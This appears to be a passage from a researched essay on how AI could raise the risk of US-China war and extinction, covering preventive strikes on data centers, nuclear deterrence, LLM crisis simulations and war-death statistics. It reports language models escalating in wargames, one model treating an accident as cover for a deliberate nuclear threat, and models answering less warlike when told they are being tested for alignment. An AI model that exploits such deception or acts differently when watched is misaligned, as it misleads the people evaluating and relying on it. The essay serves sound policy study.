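A state that fears a rival's AI project has less drastic options than full-scale war. In the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller lists possible targets, including data centers, chip factories, power supplies, AI models and researchers. An attacker could use missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination or threats. States have used or considered nearly all of these methods against rivals' nuclear weapons programs.

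These options change the preventive-war example. Suppose the declining state can strike the rival's data centers at a cost of 0.05. If the strike works and the conflict goes no further, power stays evenly balanced and the attacker gets 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. Waiting is still worth at most 0.10. Now suppose that a full war would be nuclear and would cost each side 2, twice the value of everything in dispute, so that its average result is 0.50 − 2 = −1.50. No rational government would choose that war. But if the chance that the strike escalates into it is *q*, the strike is worth

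0.45 × (1 − *q*) − 1.50 × *q*,

which is better than waiting as long as *q* is below about 18%. If the strike had only an even chance of stopping the rival's project, the limit would be about 9%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general: a government might knowingly accept a sizable risk of a war that it would never start outright.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses a widely debated proposal to keep the peace through the threat of such attacks. The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other no matter who strikes first. Under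 their proposal, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps first by secretly spoiling its training runs and in the extreme case by bombing its data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

In the model, the threat works by preventing the shift in power. A state that expects its rivals to wreck its bid for dominance has no reason to attempt it, and the rivals then have no reason to go to war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggest ways to keep the threats from escalating. Governments would state in advance how they would respond to different provocations, build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill few people, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

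Of the objections RAND researchers have raised, Rehman and colleagues' point about unequal losses, which Mueller repeats, seems to show the weakness of the nuclear analogy best. A state that is losing the AI race might accept the loss of its own data centers in exchange for destroying its rival's, because the rival would lose more. Threats to retaliate in kind would not deter it. This makes its threat of sabotage more believable, which helps the proposal, but it also gives the lagging state a reason to attack a leader that has made no bid for dominance.

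Mueller also doubts that the United States could make itself vulnerable enough to reassure China. American AI development is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to several private companies, which would have to accept being vulnerable. Nuclear vulnerability arose without such cooperation because missile defense is physically hard and a few warheads can do enormous damage.

States would also have difficulty deciding when sabotage is justified. An exact line can make a threat more credible, but Mueller notes that it also lets a rival safely go right up to it. For AI, the line would have to separate ordinary progress from a bid for dominance, and outsiders can hardly observe the difference. A state that attacks covertly and expects to remain unidentified also has little reason to fear retaliation. The attacks easiest to hide may also do the least damage, so they might only delay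 a project that a visible strike could stop.

Critics of the proposal have suggested calmer alternatives. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple, so that attacking it would achieve little. This is nearly the opposite of deliberate vulnerability, and Mueller acknowledges that a country can't fully pursue both.

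Resilience makes a limited strike less tempting, but it does not solve the commitment problem. A rival that could no longer stop the leader with sabotage would have to choose between full-scale war and waiting. Waiting is tolerable only if the rival could still defend itself after the leader's breakthrough, which depends on what advanced AI can do to nuclear deterrence.

### Whether AI would give a decisive advantage

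In an essay for Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let its owner take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state. This argument challenges the premise that makes AI look so dangerous in the bargaining model, which Fearon published thirty years earlier. The essay covers everything from today's AI to superintelligence.

Fearon argues that even explosive economic growth would not let an AI power conquer a nuclear rival. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which was necessary before 1945. North Korea, for example, has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous.

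To escape this situation, the AI power would need either a disarming first strike or an almost perfect defense. Fearon thinks both are improbable.

A disarming strike would have to eliminate the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at nearly the same time. Even if it faced only ten submarines and had a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, there would be about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one would survive to retaliate. A real attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it against the actual target. Better AI might improve the odds at each step, but Fearon doubts that it could give a leader justified confidence in the whole operation.

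The defender could also respond by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and choosing its movements at random. If AI made the oceans transparent, a country could move its missile submarines into large lakes. Fearon mentions Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai as possibilities for the United States, Russia and China.

Missile defense faces similar problems. Attackers can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or more missiles and decoys than the defense can handle. If the defense became nearly perfect, attackers could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the defender's country or send them underwater to its ports. Partly in response to American work on missile defense, Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses cannot stop.

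This argument is strong evidence against a reliably decisive first strike, but weaker evidence that nobody will ever try one. Fearon allows that AI could improve a first strike's odds of success against an unprepared rival until that rival adapts, and that the adaptations could be dangerous too. During an intense crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to strike, and better first-strike weapons would increase that fear. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely, but calls this a guess.

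The risk of war also depends on how fast AI improves. Countermeasures such as new submarines take years to build, so if an AI system could design and direct an attack within months, a country might be exposed before it could respond. Fearon replies that new weapons also take time, because factories have to produce them and armed forces have to learn to use them. This is less reassuring about cyberattacks on command systems, which need far less production than a fleet of drones. But Fearon points out that disabling those systems would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the other country's weapons or overthrow its government.

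If Fearon is right, advanced AI leaves the cost of a full-scale war very high. The break-even cost in the preventive-war example was 0.40, and a nuclear exchange over anything short of national survival would cost far more than that. This holds even if AI would eventually end nuclear deterrence, because a state considering a preventive war today faces today's weapons. If fighting now means destruction, the state may do better to give up later influence. To choose war, it would need to believe that losing the race was almost as bad as nuclear war.

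Countries may still choose war when its costs are high. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear escalation. The side that cares more may win even if its army is weaker. AI could also help a country seize territory that its rival valued less than its own survival. Fearon gives the example of China trying to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Such a conflict could begin as a limited war and still put the nuclear arsenals at risk. However, Fearon suspects that better targeting would favor defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground.

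In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the American think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Jacob Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance. A government would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and find uses where it was cheaper or better than the alternatives. Sometimes the conversion would fail. Stokes also doubts that AGI is the main goal of China's AI community the way it is for Silicon Valley.

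This makes a sudden, decisive shift in power less likely, but Stokes still expects the race to raise the risk of military conflict. One country might be on the verge of AGI while the other is not, or only one might already have it. It may be hard to tell these situations apart, which would leave the lagging country unsure whether it still had time to act.

### What leaders believe

The preventive-war example applies whether the coming shift in power is real or imaginary. Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. If Chinese leaders thought an American system would soon be able to neutralize their nuclear forces, Fearon's reasons for doubt would make war less likely only if those leaders shared them.

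The same condition applies in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, which is skeptical of AGI's military advantages and concludes that preventive conflict should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers agree. That condition may be hard to meet, because companies and commentators have strong incentives to tell governments the opposite. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its power, but notes that the American government has little influence on this debate compared with companies trying to attract investment.

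There is a little evidence that beliefs of this kind affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting reward to whoever got it first favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants in an exercise face no real consequences for being aggressive, and people with hawkish views may also be more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage. The result still fits Mueller's argument, and the wish to bypass normal procedures is worrying because they help prevent a rash attack.

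The reaction to the CNAS report is a more concrete example. Stokes recommended that American officials rehearse a scenario in which China nears AGI, to work out when and how they might intervene. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) presented this to American readers under a headline about bombing Chinese data centers. The possible measures did include such strikes, even before China had AGI. But the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes Stokes as calling them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

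Chinese readers heard about the proposal within days. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reported that critics considered it extremely reckless. They objected that it used a technology that did not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, and pushed a technological rivalry toward open war. A Chinese official who already suspected the United States of planning such strikes could easily take the report as confirmation, even though one think-tank report is not American policy. That official might then see a reason to move AI projects into hardened or secret sites, which would make China's progress even harder to judge from outside.

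Mueller does not conclude that war is likely. AI could cause one only if leaders acquired a new motive to attack and deterrence also failed. Deterrence between states usually succeeds, and leaders tend to avoid wars they recognize as very risky. China might also be content to let the United States reach AGI first, and then to copy the technology and concentrate on using it better. In that case, a preventive attack would destroy the research China hoped to copy.

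Japan's leaders chose a disastrous war when they attacked the United States in 1941, because their prospects under peace also looked desperate. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who faced a decisive loss in the AI race might feel much the same. He counts reassurance as part of deterrence because a threat of punishment works only if the other side has a tolerable alternative to fighting. The American and Chinese leaders made some progress toward reassurance in May 2026, when they discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

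### RAND's six routes to war

*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), by Burdette, Mueller and two RAND colleagues, examines preventive war and five other ways AI might lead to war. The table is based on RAND's summary of the article and adds how each route relates to the bargaining model.

| Route | How AI might lead to war | Relation to the bargaining model |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the balance of power | A stronger state sees new opportunities for aggression | Its chance of winning rises, so it demands better terms |
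| Preventive war | A state fears its rival's future strength | Commitment problem |
| Cheaper aggression | War costs fewer lives and less equipment | Lower costs leave fewer deals that both sides prefer to war |
| Upheaval at home | Leaders attack abroad to divert anger over economic and social disruption | Leaders may gain from a war that harms their country |
| Accident | An AI system takes military action that nobody intended | No government chooses the war |
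| Bad advice | AI tools give leaders false or overly hawkish recommendations | Leaders misjudge their chances or the costs |

The third route can combine with the second. If drones and other AI weapons cut the cost of war from 0.45 to 0.15, the declining state in the earlier example would switch from peace to war even if nothing else changed. Such a cut matters much less between nuclear powers, because lowering the cost of conventional fighting does little to reduce the harm from losing cities.

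Burdette and colleagues judged all six routes unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to contain crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight give governments chances to stop. These are good reasons to reject the claim that an AI race makes war probable. They are weaker evidence about *w*, the amount AI adds to the chance of war, because most of these restraints already operate and help explain why the existing risk is low. War could remain unlikely in any given year even if AI added several percentage points to the chance of war by 2050.

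Mueller also expects the restraints to remain strongest against major wars, because the harm those wars would cause is obvious, and to be weaker against smaller or better-hidden attacks. If AI leads either government to choose violence, that government is therefore more likely to start with sabotage or a limited strike than with a general war. The danger to humanity would then depend largely on whether the two sides could keep the conflict from escalating.

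## How AI could turn a crisis into a war nobody wanted

A war can start, or grow much larger, even if neither government expects to gain by fighting. AI could contribute in at least three ways. Leaders could act on misleading advice from AI systems, automated forces could react to each other faster than people can intervene, and new weapons could leave less time for a nuclear decision. Nuclear deterrence is less effective against these failures than against a planned attack, because fear of the consequences cannot stop leaders from taking a step whose consequences they misjudge.

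### How misleading advice could lead to war

Suppose China blockades Taiwan, and the American president's staff use an AI system to summarize intelligence, predict how China would respond to a naval escort, and draft options. The system wrongly predicts that China will back down. Because the staff are short of time, they pass on the prediction without checking it, and the president orders the escort. Chinese ships open fire, and the United States now has to decide how to respond to an attack. AI would be the cause of the resulting war only if its advice was worse than what human advisers would have given and leaders followed it.

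*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) studied how readily people follow such advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, sometimes a wrong one, from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answer. Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing, but whether it was an AI made little difference to them.

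This suggests that military training can help, but the two surveys took place three years apart, and sorting aircraft is very different from advising a president. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate. Better AI could therefore make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. Too little trust can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues write that the combat system of the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected its output and shot down the plane, Iran Air Flight 655.

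### Nuclear use in 95% of games

Most evidence about the advice itself comes from crisis simulations in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders or their advisers. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that most models escalated. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models in both studies are long out of date.

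The best-known recent study comes from King's College London. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn worked as follows:

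1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move.
2. It announced what it intended to do, and separately chose what it would actually do. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers.
3. The simulation revealed both moves at once. The side with the more aggressive move generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the moves.
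4. A nuclear-level move, which could be as mild as a verbal warning, had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

A side won outright by gaining enough territory. Twelve of the games also had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

In 95% of games (20 of 21), at least one side reached the threshold for what Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, a strike on a single military target. However, two of the higher options are only threats to destroy cities, so a model could pass the threshold without firing a weapon, and the true share of games with nuclear use may be lower. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) adds to the confusion by using the same figure for nuclear threats and for nuclear use.

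Escalation usually stopped short of all-out nuclear war. Models threatened cities or went further in 76% of games, but a model launched a full strategic attack only three times. Two of those were accidents: GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step, and the simulation raised it to the maximum. Gemini launched the third deliberately, in a scenario where it had been told that the side striking first would probably survive and dominate. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes other AI simulations in which nuclear strikes were also mostly limited, and often ended in stalemate or bargaining.

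No model in Payne's games chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Deadlines also seemed to make escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the deadline scenarios differed in other ways too, and in two of the four, the model was told that its country or government faced destruction.

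The rules probably explain much of these results. Escalation won territory, and victory depended on territory regardless of how many people died. A threat to destroy cities counted for little until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so both sides had a reason to use one. The models never saw the scoring formula, but they could learn from what happened each turn.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. League and Dawson had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players avoided war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. However, League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so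 it is unclear which difference from Payne's game mattered. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes escalation to the training data instead, because it contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis.

### Tests with single questions and human players

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, without using a game. They described 76 crises and asked each model to recommend one of five actions. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

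These results are closer to Payne's than they look. An average game in Payne's study involved about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

So a model that almost never recommends a nuclear strike could still be dangerous in a long crisis if leaders always followed its advice. Payne's rules may explain the large remaining gap between 47% and 95%.

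The recommendations were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times. For 24% of the crisis prompts, the same model recommended nuclear threats or use at least once and something milder at least once. Two officials could ask the same model the same question and bring a president conflicting advice. The language may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

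Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with humans, so none of this shows that AI advice is worse than human advice. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students who had the same briefings and choices in four exercises, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan. In the first round, the two models that matched the students' choices most often did so slightly more than half the time. In the second, no model matched them more than a third of the time. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions as the crises went on.

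Students are a weak substitute for experienced officials, and a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong. But the drop in agreement suggests that a test of one decision is a poor guide to how a model would advise leaders through a long crisis.

### Whether governments would give AI this role

In some simulations, AI systems decide on nuclear war, but governments might never allow this. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary on this research, gives several reasons. An enemy could manipulate the data an AI system receives, and there are no past nuclear wars to train it on. Political leaders would also refuse to give up the most important decision of their lives. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for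 proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

In late 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of launch decisions.

The commentary argues convincingly that a machine will not soon order a nuclear strike, but its case is weaker on AI advice. It considers a leader nearly as unlikely to consult an AI about a strike, yet a president who never does so may still read assessments that staff prepared with one. Payne agrees that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos. In an interview for Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he said that models already advise human strategists. A promise about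 who orders a launch, like the one Biden and Xi made, does not stop governments from using AI for intelligence, early warning and conventional attacks.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran showed that militaries want AI most for targeting. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that American commanders relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to identify targets. It gave them information in minutes that used to take hours or days. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, an average of one every four minutes. Iran also used AI to track and target ships and helicopters. AI Frontiers notes that nobody has linked AI to the decision to go to war.

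The Iran war supports the view that militaries use AI mainly for conventional fighting. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war could not show whether fast targeting is safe against a country that has them. In a war with China, the same methods might select as targets missile launchers that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) reports that experts find it increasingly hard to keep nuclear and conventional decisions apart.

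The AI Frontiers commentary argues that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and speed. Before the First World War, Germany stayed in the naval race although it launched only 59% as many large warships as Britain. China now deters the United States with about 16% as many nuclear warheads. Leaders would not tolerate gaps this large if they expected AI to give the winner a decisive advantage, which is the fear behind preventive war. They might also believe, as many European leaders wrongly did in 1914, that new technology favors whoever attacks first.

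### Forces that react to each other

Automation creates a separate danger when forces can respond without waiting for a person. For example, American and Chinese drones might be patrolling near Taiwan with instructions to answer hostile moves when a Chinese drone jams an American one. The American system classifies the jamming as preparation for an attack and sends more drones, and the Chinese system classifies their arrival the same way. By the time commanders look at their screens, the drones are shooting at each other and nobody can tell which side started it.

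Whether such an exchange grows depends on both systems together. Suppose the American system answers each Chinese move with one that is 0.9 times as forceful, while the Chinese system answers each American move with one that is 1.3 times as forceful (invented numbers). Each full round then multiplies the force by

0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17,

and after 20 rounds the exchange is 1.17²⁰ ≈ 23 times as intense. If a round takes 15 seconds, this takes five minutes. A test of the American system by itself would find only restraint. With a Chinese multiplier of 1.05, the force would shrink by about 5% per round and the clash would fade out, however fast the systems were. Speed determines how long people have to stop an exchange, but not whether it escalates.

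There is little direct evidence on how likely this is. AI Frontiers expects rival military AI systems to meet for the first time in a real confrontation, because no country will reveal its true capabilities beforehand. *Algorithmic Stability*, a report by the American think tank CSIS, describes wargames with experienced human players in which gaps in knowledge about a rival's algorithms made escalation more likely, but only once the countries were already fighting below the nuclear threshold. On this evidence, automation is more likely to enlarge a war than to start one. China's leaders also want to direct operations from Beijing, which makes them less likely to let machines retaliate on their own.

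Payne's accident rule also shows how models might respond to an unintended move. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, but that figure mostly reflects the probabilities built into the simulation, so the responses are more informative. The models could have explained publicly that an escalation was accidental, but some instead reasoned that their opponent's confusion was useful. Claude, for example, saw an accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. A human government might be tempted to exploit an accident in the same way.

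### Less time for a nuclear decision

A weapon can make war more likely even if the AI inside it works perfectly. An AI Frontiers commentary gives the example of boost-glide missiles, which use AI to steer around sensors and defenses, so they get much closer before anyone detects them. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and choose a response. According to the commentary, these missiles cut that to less than ten.

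Suppose a faulty sensor reports incoming missiles and officers need 12 minutes to discover the mistake. A president with 20 minutes to decide learns in time that the alarm is false, but one with eight minutes has to decide while it still looks real. Short deadlines also make leaders more likely to choose the first idea suggested. Some of the most dangerous options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in the first days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to reject them.

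The lost minutes are more dangerous for a government that doubts its weapons or command system would survive an attack. A government that is sure its submarines would survive can wait for confirmation and still retaliate. China probably has more reason for doubt, since it has about 600 warheads and the United States has about 3,700. It is unclear how much of this danger to count in *w*, the amount AI adds to the chance of war. Steering a missile is a narrow task that has little to do with AGI, and improvements in guidance without AI might have shortened warning times anyway.

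Less time also makes AI advice more attractive. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that supporters of such systems expect them to spot real threats and list options faster than people can. The speaker replied that failures of automated systems caused several near misses in the Cold War, and that people prevented disaster by stepping back. If GPT-5.2's behavior under deadlines is typical, leaders might turn to AI systems under the same conditions that make the systems' advice most aggressive.

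### What training and testing could change

Developers can probably make AI advice less aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested two simple measures requiring little expertise, and both gave promising first results in limiting escalation. The experiment used one small model without safety training, so larger models may respond differently. If League and Dawson are right that escalation comes from the goals people set, officials will also need to choose those goals carefully. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs of a single model could separate the effect of goals from that of the available moves, at little cost.

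It is harder to know whether a change has worked, because models can answer differently when told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's score went down. The chance of winning had the largest influence on 17 of the models before the sentence was added, and civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 afterwards.

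If a model can tell when it is being tested, its developer might approve a system that gives a defense ministry much more warlike advice than it gave in the tests. Developers could improve the tests by hiding their purpose, repeating each question, and including long crises with deadlines. Even these tests would not show how automated forces interact, because that also depends on the rival's system. To find out, the American and Chinese militaries would have to test their systems together or share information that they normally keep secret.

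The other dangers come from human judgment and missile deployments rather than from how AI systems behave. Officers who trust a system too much need better training or clearer information about its reliability. Fear of losing the AI race depends on what leaders believe about their rivals. Warning times depend on which missiles countries deploy and where, and AI Frontiers recommends arms control for hypersonic missiles to preserve warning time.

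## How a great-power war could lead to extinction

A war between the United States and China could end humanity directly, if the fighting and its aftermath killed everyone. It could also do so indirectly, by raising the risk of another catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI. Most estimates of the direct risk this century are around 1% or lower, but the lowest is billions of times smaller than the highest. The indirect risk may be larger, but it is hard to separate from the risk from AI itself.

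### What past wars imply about the worst ones

Most wars are small, but a few are enormous. In the data Clare uses in the 80,000 Hours guide, which cover 95 wars between states since 1816, the median war killed 8,000 soldiers and the average was 334,000. The Second World War killed almost 17 million, about half of all the battle deaths. War deaths have a heavy tail, which means that extreme cases are rare but still common enough to dominate the total.

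Braumoeller described this pattern with a power law. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in deaths makes a war less likely by the same factor, however many deaths one starts from. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson found that the factor for wars was about three. That is enough for a rough estimate of the chance that a war kills everyone:

1. One war in 95 has been as deadly as the Second World War.
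2. Eight billion deaths would be about 470 times its battle deaths, which is roughly 2.7 tenfold steps.
3. Dividing by three at each step makes such a war about 19 times rarer, or 1 in 1,800.

Braumoeller's fitted curve falls somewhat faster and gives at least a 1 in 3,300 chance that any given war causes extinction. Since a new war has started about every two years, Clare calculates an extinction risk of about 0.5% over 30 years (15 wars) and 1.5% over a century (50 wars).

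These figures cover wars of every kind, most of which could not threaten humanity. Only about 4% of wars are between great powers. If those are the only wars that could end in extinction, the model implies an extinction risk of about 0.8%, or 1 in 130, for each great-power war.

There are good reasons to doubt the model at this scale. The Second World War killed about 66 million people, including civilians, so a war that killed everyone would be more than 100 times deadlier than any on record. Clare finds it hard to imagine a conventional war growing that large, because the logistics would be enormously complex and nearly every leader would want to stop long before then. A war that had killed nine-tenths of humanity would probably run out of people able and willing to keep fighting.

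Other flaws make the model understate the risk. Many of the wars in the data were fought with cannons and horses, which could not have killed billions of people no matter how long the fighting lasted. The data also leave out civilian deaths. If one civilian died for every soldier, a war with just over four billion battle deaths would be enough for extinction. By Richardson's factor, counting civilians raises the probability by only about 40%, so the change in weapons is the more serious omission.

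### Clare's estimate from weapons

Clare considered 1.5% too high and tried adding up the risks from different weapons instead. 80,000 Hours had put the chance that nuclear weapons directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at around 0.01%, and Clare attributed half of this to escalation in a major conflict. Clare then assumed that biological weapons, AI, weapons not yet invented and conventional war each add about the same amount:

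5 × 0.005% = 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000.

Only the nuclear figure is based on its own estimate. The rest of the sum is a guess that the other dangers are about as large, and Clare thinks biological weapons may be worse.

Because both methods have serious weaknesses, Clare gives a range of 0.025% to 1% for an extinction-level war this century. A smaller war could also do permanent damage. The winners of the Second World War built institutions that still shape the world, and an authoritarian winner with modern surveillance might entrench its rule everywhere. Clare thinks a war that kills 800 million people is about three times as likely as one that kills eight billion, but its long-term effects are much less clear. Clare therefore guesses that the risk of permanent damage from smaller wars is about as large as the risk of extinction, and so estimates a combined risk of 0.05% to 2% for serious damage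 to the long-term future.

### A much lower estimate from the same data

Vasco Grilo, in *Can a war cause human extinction?*, used the same historical records and concluded that the risk is astronomically low. The method has three steps:

1. Grilo calculated the share of the world's population that died as combatants in each year from 1816 to 2014, and kept the deadliest 10% of years.
2. Grilo fitted 111 types of curve to those years and extended each one to a year in which everyone dies, assuming that combatants make up half of the dead.
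3. Grilo took the median result of the 100 curves that fitted best.

The resulting annual probability was 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 1 in 16 trillion. Clare's earlier estimate, based on Braumoeller's model, was 0.95% over 77 years. That is 0.0124% a year, about two billion times as high.

Nearly all of this gap comes from the choice of curve. When Grilo used a power law, he got 0.0122% a year, almost exactly Clare's figure. Other curves fit the known wars about as well but fall much faster for larger wars. Of the curves Grilo tried, 102 explained at least 99.7% of the variation in the data, yet they gave yearly extinction risks ranging from zero to 15.7%. We cannot tell from the historical record which curve is right, because even in the worst year combatant deaths came to only 0.15% of the world's population. Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for 20 years, told Grilo that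 such calculations "are fun, but they are not science".

Grilo's very low figure also depends on using the median, which ignores a minority of alarming models no matter how alarming they are. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the power law is wrong and that the true risk is then zero. The remaining 1% still contributes

0.01 × 0.0122% ≈ 0.0001% a year,

or about 0.01% over 77 years. That is less than half of Clare's lowest estimate, but about 20 million times Grilo's.

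Grilo replies that an average lets one badly calibrated model determine the answer. The power law must also fail at some point, because it treats the step from 8 billion deaths to 80 billion like the step from 800 million to 8 billion, even though there aren't 80 billion people to kill. This is a good reason to give the power law little weight, but an estimate of 1 in 16 trillion requires giving it almost none, and nobody knows enough about enormous wars to justify that.

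In a comment on the post, Clare conceded that the earlier estimate was too high but thought Grilo had overcorrected. Clare argued that the Second World War was so large partly because of new weapons and a more connected world, and that the range of possible wars has probably shifted again since then. Grilo treats the figure as a starting point to adjust for what modern weapons can do, but is not convinced that they make much difference. The area that nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since 1962, and Grilo guesses that the risk of extinction from nuclear war this century is about 1 in 10 million.

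### Nuclear winter

Nuclear explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, but most of humanity lives too far from any likely target to die in the blasts. The greater danger is nuclear winter. Burning cities would produce huge amounts of soot, and the hottest fires might carry some of it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. That soot could block sunlight for years, so temperatures would drop and harvests would fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

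According to *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, and the toll could approach the population of the planet. Toon considers these deaths difficult to predict. Lili Xia, Toon and colleagues estimated in a 2022 paper that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, leaving about three billion alive.

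The most thorough recent review is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested. Its committee assessed existing research but did no modeling, and it left out radioactive fallout. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, from a single detonation to an exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers, and assumed that countries would use about half of their arsenals. Half of the combined American and Chinese arsenals is roughly 2,150 warheads, so an all-out war could match the largest scenario. But the United States might hold back more than half of its warheads to keep deterring Russia.

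The National Academies committee concluded that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about fires and about how people would respond. Modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in the Second World War. A blast wave can put out flames, but it can also leave smoldering rubble that later feeds a larger fire. Nobody knows how much soot would rain out before it reached the stratosphere. These uncertainties multiply, so if estimates of the fuel burned, the soot it produces and the share that rises high enough could each be wrong by a factor of three, the estimate of soot in the stratosphere could be wrong by a factor of 27.

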